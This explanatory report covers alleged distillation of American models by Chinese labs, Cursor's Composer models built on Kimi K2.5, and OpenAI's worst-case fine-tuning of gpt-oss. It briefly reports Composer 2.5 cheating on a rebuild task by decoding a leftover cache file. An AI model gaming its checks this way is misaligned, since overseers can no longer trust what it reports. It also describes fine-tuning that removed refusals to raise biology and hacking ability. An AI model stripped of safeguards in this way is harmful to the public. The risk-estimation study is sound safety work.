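A test of what a base model could become therefore goes out of date. A state holding a copy could update its estimate with fairly little compute by fine-tuning the copy on a few thousand solutions from each strong new model. Muennighoff's training run took only seven chip-hours, though a copy of a frontier model would need far more. The estimate would still be a lower bound, since more examples or on-policy grading might improve the model further.

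Even a copy of the world's strongest model is not safe from this problem, because a model's own descendants can teach it, as DeepSeek's six specialists did for V3.2. Each specialist needed to be better in only one field. A rival can use this method without releasing the specialists or any of their answers, and a state that holds only the base checkpoint would have no such teacher to test the checkpoint with.

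## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies

A company that keeps its weights secret usually sells access to the model, and a customer who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model on them. In 2026 American companies, and then American agencies, accused Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, ChatGPT and other closed models on an industrial scale. Some officials also claimed that the practice is the main reason Chinese models have nearly caught up. If they are right, the American models a Chinese company can query are a better guide to its next model than its own latest checkpoint.

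### The American accusations

OpenAI was the first to complain, in a letter of 12 February to a House of Representatives committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI said that DeepSeek was using the results to train the successor to R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and concentrated on programming agents and tool use. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered similar topics, as well as computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

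DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces worked solutions to train on. It also used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning (RL) by having it score answers against a marking scheme.

Anthropic concludes that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it competes with all three and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Anthropic can see from its logs what the companies asked Claude, but not how much better the resulting models became.

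The White House repeated the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios also acknowledged that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a point that later statements tended to omit.

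The strongest accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their central claim that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies put the volume at billions of tokens since late 2024 and listed the models involved. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The agencies said Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not claim that it had ordered them, according to Defense One (2026).

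### China's reply

China's commerce ministry answered the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique through which models learn from one another, and said companies all over the world use it, including American ones. It said distillation helps models learn more efficiently and makes better use of human knowledge. It accused the United States of politicising a normal technical and commercial matter to suppress competition, protect its monopoly in computing power and data, and keep other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI.

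The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard. Chinese companies offer their open models to businesses everywhere, the spokesperson said, and some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of them. Yet Washington, by this account, calls the practice aggressive when Chinese companies do it. The ministry said it was open to constructive talks, noting that the two heads of state had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

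The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google distils its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. In at least one clear case, an American company has also learned from a Chinese model. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the supervised fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

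The double standard is harder to show, because the American complaint is mainly about permission. Thinking Machines had a lawful way to use Kimi's outputs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on training competing models with theirs. Toner treats the Chinese companies' conduct as a breach of contract that might, in some circumstances, also count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the 24,000 accounts. But American AI companies are defending lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers whose work they trained on without asking, so it is awkward for them to insist on permission.

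### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for a November report, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

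In a paper from February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, describe a less direct use. They had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. A test of the smaller model's own programming would probably not measure this skill.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then reuse it in training many times.

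These documents establish that Chinese developers distil American models and that some of them say so openly, but not that they do so on the scale the agencies allege. The two experiments above were small. The government documents that Reuters found encourage distillation in general, partly to make AI cheaper for Chinese factories, but do not call for distilling American models. Jamestown's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* takes a darker view of the Chinese literature. It finds a deliberate effort to acquire step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive ability to build and the one in which American developers lead most clearly. Much of the work it discusses comes from researchers connected to the armed forces and the defence industry.

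### Comparing the volumes

Anthropic counted exchanges, but the data used to train a student model is measured in tokens. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies the same assumption to each company and compares the result with the 4.3 billion tokens on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1.

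| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.3–0.9 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 8–20 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 30–76 |

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that even a third of the total would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". That is an exaggeration, because a third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS gives for R1's set. The split was also very uneven, and DeepSeek's share would have been smaller than R1's set.

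Lambert's estimate depends on how long Claude's answers were. When Claude only graded an answer, it may have written a few hundred tokens. If the average was 1,000 tokens, MiniMax's total falls to 13 billion, about three times the size of R1's set. But Anthropic could count only activity it detected on its own models, and the advisory lists many models from other companies. The true total could therefore be much higher or much lower than Lambert's estimate.

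Even the lower figures are substantial for post-training. Lambert's institute used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and he thought 150 to 400 billion could meaningfully improve a model. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible. But the whole amount is at most 1.2 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If a model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, as Gudibande and colleagues concluded, distillation on this scale would add skills much more than knowledge.

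The volume of distilled data is a poor guide to its effect. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics contest by training it on 1,000 well-chosen solutions. Lambert mentions that training on a strong teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse. The agencies seem to have inferred the importance of distillation largely from its scale, which is weak evidence because large-scale distillation may not help much and a small amount can be enough.

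### How much of the progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne.

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines how much of a tenfold gap distillation could make up. The estimate varies widely with the test. After DeepSeek trained Qwen models on solutions from R1, the models reached scores on science questions that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute. Their scores on a mathematics test would have taken at least a hundred times as much.

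Broader evidence suggests a smaller effect. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed to that result, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on the effect of distillation. It tentatively concludes that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap several times over without closing it. A fourfold saving, for example, would leave the follower short by a factor of 2.5. A saving of that size would make distillation very important, more so than the phrase "one factor" suggests. But this is an estimate of what distillation can do, and nobody has shown that any of the six companies achieved it.

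The evidence on DeepSeek is better, and it counts against the agencies' claim. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason through RL without a teacher model, then used its own models as teachers for R1 and V3.2. V3-Base's pretraining data included text from OpenAI's models, which may have made the RL easier, but by DeepSeek's account, the step that made R1 a strong reasoner did not require outputs from American models. This account comes from the accused company, but it is detailed enough for others to test.

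Two of the advisory's claims also fit poorly with the models' release dates. According to CyberScoop, the advisory lists Grok 4 among the teachers of R1 and of a model called "R3", which may be a mistake for V3. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, after both R1 and its May update, so only later models could have been distilled from it. The advisory also lists Anthropic's Fable 5 as a teacher for Moonshot's models. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 arrived too late to have influenced Kimi K3 much, though it could help Moonshot's next model.

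Lambert thinks distillation matters most at the beginning of post-training, when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own. A few solutions from a leading model can get the student started. The developer still has to generate and filter more data and run large-scale RL, which requires the student to produce its own attempts. As RL has grown, distillation has contributed a smaller share of the final result. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, similarly argues that frontier outputs give reasoning a very useful start but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

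Both write as technical commentators, and neither has inside knowledge of the accused companies. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, was more cautious. She told the Senate that public information does not show how much distillation contributes, but that distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor.

CNAS makes the best case on the other side, arguing that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be very unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. CNAS also cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". It notes that China has fewer firms selling expert-written data and RL tasks, so Chinese developers may be getting from American models what American developers buy from contractors.

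The argument from effort is sound, but it shows only that the companies expected the benefit to justify the effort, which could be true of a method that added only a few points. The argument from data seems stronger, particularly for MiniMax, which directed 13 million exchanges at one group of skills.

Training the same base model twice, with and without the distilled data, would directly test the effect of distillation. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because the base model and training data belong to the Chinese company, the distilled data is scattered across American providers, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to spend limited resources on programming.

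On this evidence, "core" is too strong a word for DeepSeek. It may be fair for MiniMax's programming agents, where the alleged volume was large and the target was narrow. Too little evidence has been published to judge whether it fits Alibaba, StepFun or Z.AI.

### Sanctions, bills and chips

On 22 April, the day before NSTM-4, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A second, bipartisan bill in October was milder and would have the federal standards agency NIST develop guidance on countering distillation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

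In June a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The administration held off on this penalty to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

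By mid-October the United States had still not put the open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). On 21 October China's commerce ministry again said it opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

On 16 November the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, the most serious measure so far. American AI companies were tightening access to their models at the same time. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

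A slowdown in Chinese releases next year would be weak evidence that distillation had been essential, because the companies are losing access to chips and American models at the same time. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation alone would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

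### Descent without weights

All of the accusations could be true even if none of the six companies ever had an American model's weights. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax trained its model partly on Claude's outputs, but an inspector who searched MiniMax's computers for a copy of Claude would not find one. CNAS points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights and that distillation bypasses those protections.

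Toner stresses that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, can modify the model and avoids the cost of training it. Someone who distills the model gets help with particular stages of training and still needs a base model, chips and a capable team. Weights are therefore more valuable to guard, but guarding them does not prevent distillation as long as the company sells access to the model.

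The link between Claude and a student model is sometimes very faint. A student trained on Claude's solutions learns from text that Claude wrote. When Claude only cleans a dataset or grades the student's attempts, the student trains on other people's text or its own, and Claude influences only which examples are kept or rewarded. The student still belongs to Claude's lineage, because a grade is also an output, but its training data might not contain any sentences by Claude.

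There is also no natural way to measure how much of a model comes from other models whose outputs it was trained on. An inspector can say that R1 started from all of V3-Base's weights, but nobody could say what fraction of Kimi K3 comes from each of the 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used, even by counting the tokens from each.

Distillation can also pass through several models. Once one Chinese company has trained on an American model and released the result, others can distil the released model without querying the original. An American company may also have distilled an American model indirectly in this way. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling, so if Claude's outputs helped to train Kimi, Inkling derives partly from Claude, quite possibly without Thinking Machines knowing it.

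Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This may be the report's most telling detail for a state trying to forecast a rival's progress, because someone who had obtained MiniMax's weights the week before and tested them thoroughly could not have taken the new teacher model into account.

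## Composer 2: a coding model built on Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI, one of the companies accused of distilling American models, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Cursor, a San Francisco start-up that sells a program in which software developers work with AI agents, built its own model for those agents, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor wanted its own model because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models.

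The launch announcement did not mention a base model. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found it within hours by passing the program's traffic through a local proxy and reading the model's internal name in an outgoing request, which pointed to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

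Fynn could identify the base model from the traffic only because Cursor had not replaced a revealing label with a neutral one.

K2.5 builds on Kimi K2, so if American agencies are right about how Moonshot trained K2, Composer 2 also descends from American models.

### Choosing the base

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion per token. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company chose it over DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, a model from Z.AI. Cursor used three main tests:

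| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming knowledge (per cent correct) | 68.9 | 83.2 | 79.2 |
| Reconstructing code after many edits (average error, lower is better) | 66 | 86 | 92 |
| Predicting Cursor's private code (total loss in millions, lower is better) | 11.75 | 13.81 | 14.11 |

The knowledge questions came from cases where an earlier Composer model had needed to search the web or read a software library's source code. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest on the other two tests, but Cursor preferred Kimi because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor does not report training the other two models in the same way, so it is unknown whether Kimi was the best choice.

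Cursor deliberately ignored how well the candidates worked as agents, because it had found that such scores predict the final result less well. Reinforcement learning (RL) can change those abilities drastically. Kimi would have looked like a poor choice by its agent score, since it got 36.0 per cent on CursorBench, the company's own test, slightly below the 38.0 per cent of Cursor's first model, Composer 1. A state that judged a copied model by its current performance as an agent could likewise underestimate what the model could do after further training.

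### Continued pretraining on code

Cursor first continued Kimi's training on a large body of text, most of it code. It did most of this training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then a shorter stretch on sequences of up to 256,000. It then did a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The company does not say how many tokens it used.

Cursor tracked progress by the model's loss on Cursor's private code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60 per cent has a loss of 0.51. Perplexity, which Cursor also uses, is e raised to the average loss, so these losses correspond to perplexities of 2 and 1.67. The loss fell log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the training reduced it by roughly the same amount.

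Better code prediction is useful to Cursor only if it leads to a better agent after RL. The researchers tested whether it does on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a smaller Alibaba model with about 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion per token. They made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, then gave each the same light fine-tuning and RL run. The lower a version's loss before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

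The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggested the same pattern, and Cursor's result extends it to practical programming. But Cursor's result is based on three versions of one small model. Cursor also measured all three after the same number of steps, which cannot show whether the extra pretraining raised the level that RL could eventually reach or just got the model there sooner. Khatri and colleagues treat these as separate quantities, and a forecaster would need both.

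### Reinforcement learning in Cursor's own product

In the second stage, the model worked on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, using the same tools as the real product. It never trained on the same task twice. Each attempt had its own virtual machine with a complete development environment, and each of Cursor's computing clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines.

Cursor used a variant of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, and like DeepSeek's later models it did not divide each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. The reason is easy to see in a small example. Suppose that four attempts all solve a task, but one loses a hundredth of a point for poor style, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. With the division, the last attempt's advantage is

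(0.99 − 0.9975) / 0.00433 ≈ −1.73.

If that attempt had failed completely and earned 0, its advantage would also have been −1.73, so the original formula gives a trivial flaw the same penalty as a complete failure. Without the division, the advantage is −0.0075 for the flaw and −0.75 for the failure.

Style mattered because Cursor rewarded more than correct code. It penalised slow work with the function

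C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor does not give its values. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, while going from 99 units to 102 costs only 0.3. The model therefore had a strong reason to be quick on easy tasks and much less reason to stop early on hard ones. It learned to make several tool calls at once.

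When a task was too long to fit in its context, the model summarized its work and continued from the summary. The final reward applied to the whole chain of work and summaries, so training also reinforced the summaries that had helped. Cursor had to correct some unwanted behaviors during training, such as the model writing long reasoning in code comments.

Cursor could build these tasks, tools and rewards because it already ran the product in which the finished model would work.

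### Average and best-of-k scores

Composer 2's average score and its best-of-k score, which counts the best of several attempts at each task, both rose during RL. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions as well as repeating known ones more reliably (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*).

Most earlier evidence on whether RL adds abilities came from much smaller models solving short problems, whereas Composer 2 works on long agent tasks. Cheng and colleagues showed that a rise in best-of-k does not prove a new ability, and Cursor does not report giving the starting model hundreds or thousands of attempts. Still, the result shows that RL need not narrow what a model can do in repeated attempts.

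### How much better than Kimi?

The table gives each model's score as a percentage. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools, and scores can vary considerably between harnesses.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
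| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |

In Cursor's harness, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The last two gains shrink to 10.9 and 0.7 points if Moonshot's reported scores for Kimi are used instead. Cursor describes the two models as similar on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 had a great deal of training in Cursor's harness and Kimi had no special training in it, so familiarity with the harness probably explains part of the gain. Moonshot may also have chosen a setup that suited Kimi, in which case using its figures understates the gain.

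CursorBench has advantages as a test. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, so the solutions are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The tasks are also larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The median task changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, and the median description has 390 characters. In one example, an engineer complains that an operation reports failure even though later attempts succeeded, and the model has to trace the problem through misleading logs to a fault in another tool.

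But CursorBench also favours a model trained to do what Cursor's users tend to want. Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 3 points on CursorBench, while it trailed the best reported scores for Opus 4.6 by about 4 points on each of the two public tests.

The gain on Terminal-Bench is better evidence of broader skill, because many of its tasks are abstract puzzles, such as working out chess moves, that have little to do with ordinary software work. But all three benchmarks still consist of computer tasks. Cursor says it specialised the model entirely in coding, and it reports no scores in science, medicine or general knowledge. Composer 2 could be worse than Kimi in those fields, much as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model was weak at conversation. The scores show that further training turned Kimi into a much better coding agent for Cursor's purposes, but they provide very little evidence about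 its general ability.

### Composer 2.5, from the same checkpoint

Later in 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, also built on Kimi K2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions a new round of continued pretraining with a different optimiser, which suggests, without directly stating, that Cursor went back to Kimi's weights instead of continuing from Composer 2.

Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench, 7.6 points more than Composer 2, and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 6.1 points more. The SWE-bench Multilingual score was clearly above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi, which Composer 2 had barely passed. Cursor made CursorBench harder between the two releases. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the earlier version and, Cursor reports, 52.2 on the harder one. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on the harder version, a gain of 11 points.

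Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To create some of them, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it so that the program's tests passed. Composer 2.5 became good enough to cheat, in one case by working out the format of a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code.

Cursor also changed how the model learned from small mistakes. One wrong tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so the researchers inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded the model's next-token probabilities. They then trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint, so it doesn't require a stronger model.

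### How much compute Cursor added

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder instead reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the compute at 85 per cent. Build Fast with AI, a company blog, interprets Cursor's chart as splitting the remaining 15 per cent equally between Kimi K2 and the further training that produced K2.5.

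Whatever amount of compute Moonshot used to train the base, Cursor added 3 times that amount to make Composer 2 and 5.7 times that amount to make Composer 2.5, or 1.9 times as much as for Composer 2.

Converting B into FLOP requires Moonshot's token counts, which Cursor's figures do not include. The estimate here assumes 15 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 and another 15 trillion for K2.5. The equal shares in the chart fit two stages of similar size but do not confirm the number. By the six-operations rule, the base then took

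6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Each 10 trillion tokens added or removed would change this figure by 1.9 × 10^24, and the totals below would change in proportion. The formula also excludes Moonshot's own RL.

The larger doubt is about what Cursor counted. If its shares refer to FLOP, its work on Composer 2 took 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be enough for continued pretraining on 90 trillion tokens, three times the assumed total for Kimi. If Cursor had used it all for RL, at about ten operations per weight for each token, it would have covered 54 trillion tokens, or 540 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, though much shorter ones. Estimating compute from operations per weight leaves out the extra computation for attention in long texts, so the true token counts would be lower, but still surprisingly high.

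Cursor may instead have counted chip-hours or money. R1-Zero's share of compute was about six times larger in chip-hours than in FLOP. Applying that factor to all of Cursor's training gives a low estimate, since continued pretraining uses chips much more efficiently than RL. The table shows both readings in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Base | Added by Cursor, if shares are FLOP | Total | Added by Cursor, if shares are chip-hours | Total |
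|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.8 | 17 | 23 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.8 | 33 | 38 | 5.4 | 11 |

Even the lowest figure for Cursor's own training, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is close to the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Training R1 from V3 took only about 5.5 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining V3, but by Cursor's count, its further training of Kimi K2.5 used several times as much compute as training the base model.

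### Why each update was only a few gigabytes

During RL, one group of chips updates the weights while another uses them to generate attempts, so the second group needs a new copy after every step. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi takes up about 2 terabytes. Cursor sent only the differences from the previous version, which compressed to a few gigabytes even though training could change every weight.

The explanation is rounding. Training changes the precise master copy of the weights, while the copy that generates text is coarser. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose that a training step moves a weight of that size by 0.000001. The precise copy changes, but the rounded copy changes only if the weight happens to cross the boundary between two possible values. The chance of that is

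0.000001 / 0.00012 ≈ 0.8 per cent.

Measurements agree well with this calculation. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of BF16 weights change between updates in mainstream RL training, and that 0.61 per cent changed in one comparison. The sender therefore needs to transmit only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a method that makes updates about 79 times smaller this way and reproduces the new rounded weights exactly.

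At that rate, an update for Kimi would take about 26 gigabytes. Cursor's updates were smaller, perhaps because Cursor generated attempts with many of the weights rounded to four bits, which hides even more of the small changes.

Thousands of small updates can add up to a large gain in ability over a training run. Their size also makes it easier to spread training across sites. Cursor generated attempts on separate clusters in the United States and Europe, each of which rebuilt the current weights from files in ordinary cloud storage. An inspector looking for one enormous data centre could overlook an operation like this.

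Small updates would also be easier to steal than a whole model, but each one works only with the exact checkpoint before it. A thief with Kimi's public weights would still need the version produced by Cursor's continued pretraining and every update since. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker got into a data store that Cursor shared with Fireworks, which had run inference for Cursor's RL. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker copied records of coding agents at work and later accessed some of Cursor's source code. The company does not list weights among the stolen material, but the agent records could still help someone train a rival agent.

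Cursor also describes training Composer on users' reactions and releasing an improved checkpoint several times a day. An agreement that limited only one exact set of weights would not cover the newest checkpoint within hours.

### No Composer 3 so far

Cursor had not released a successor to Composer 2.5 by late November 2026. In a thread on its user forum, *Please release Composer 3 soon*, a Cursor employee said the company still planned new models of that size. One user guessed that the work on Composer 3 had gone into Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes Grok 4.5 as the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the Cursor program was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

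When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor said that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. That model would not reuse Kimi's weights, much as DeepSeek's V4 did not reuse V3's. Cursor would still use the tasks, training methods and records of agents at work that it built up while improving Kimi.

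## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. Developers of open models had mostly tested how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to what it will do after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to make it as capable as they could in biology and in hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning and kept the resulting weights private.

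Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good software for reinforcement learning, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips, but without the ability to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. A seven-figure budget would buy between about a quarter and more than twice as many hours, so the upper part of that range would cover the run. The attacker's main obstacles would be a lack of expertise and data, and the cost of failed experiments. Wallace and colleagues do not disclose how much compute they used.

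Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. This cut refusals to almost zero without reducing its general abilities. The rest aimed to improve one field at a time. One version trained on biology questions with a web browser, and the other trained on hacking contests. OpenAI used the same in-house RL system that it used for its reasoning models.

### How the fine-tuned models scored

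The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table compares the biology version of gpt-oss with experts and with o3. The expert scores are percentages.

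| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54 | below | below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4 | below | below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80 | below | 1 point above |
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20 | above | below |

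How the models compare with experts depends on which expert score is used. On practical knowledge, 80 per cent is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and every model OpenAI tested did better than that. Gpt-oss's one-point lead over o3 is within the margin of error, and o3 scores higher in the model card, which reports on the final release rather than a slightly earlier checkpoint.

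SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending the refusals and using the browser. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. Much of the fine-tuning therefore brought out or supplemented knowledge the model already had.

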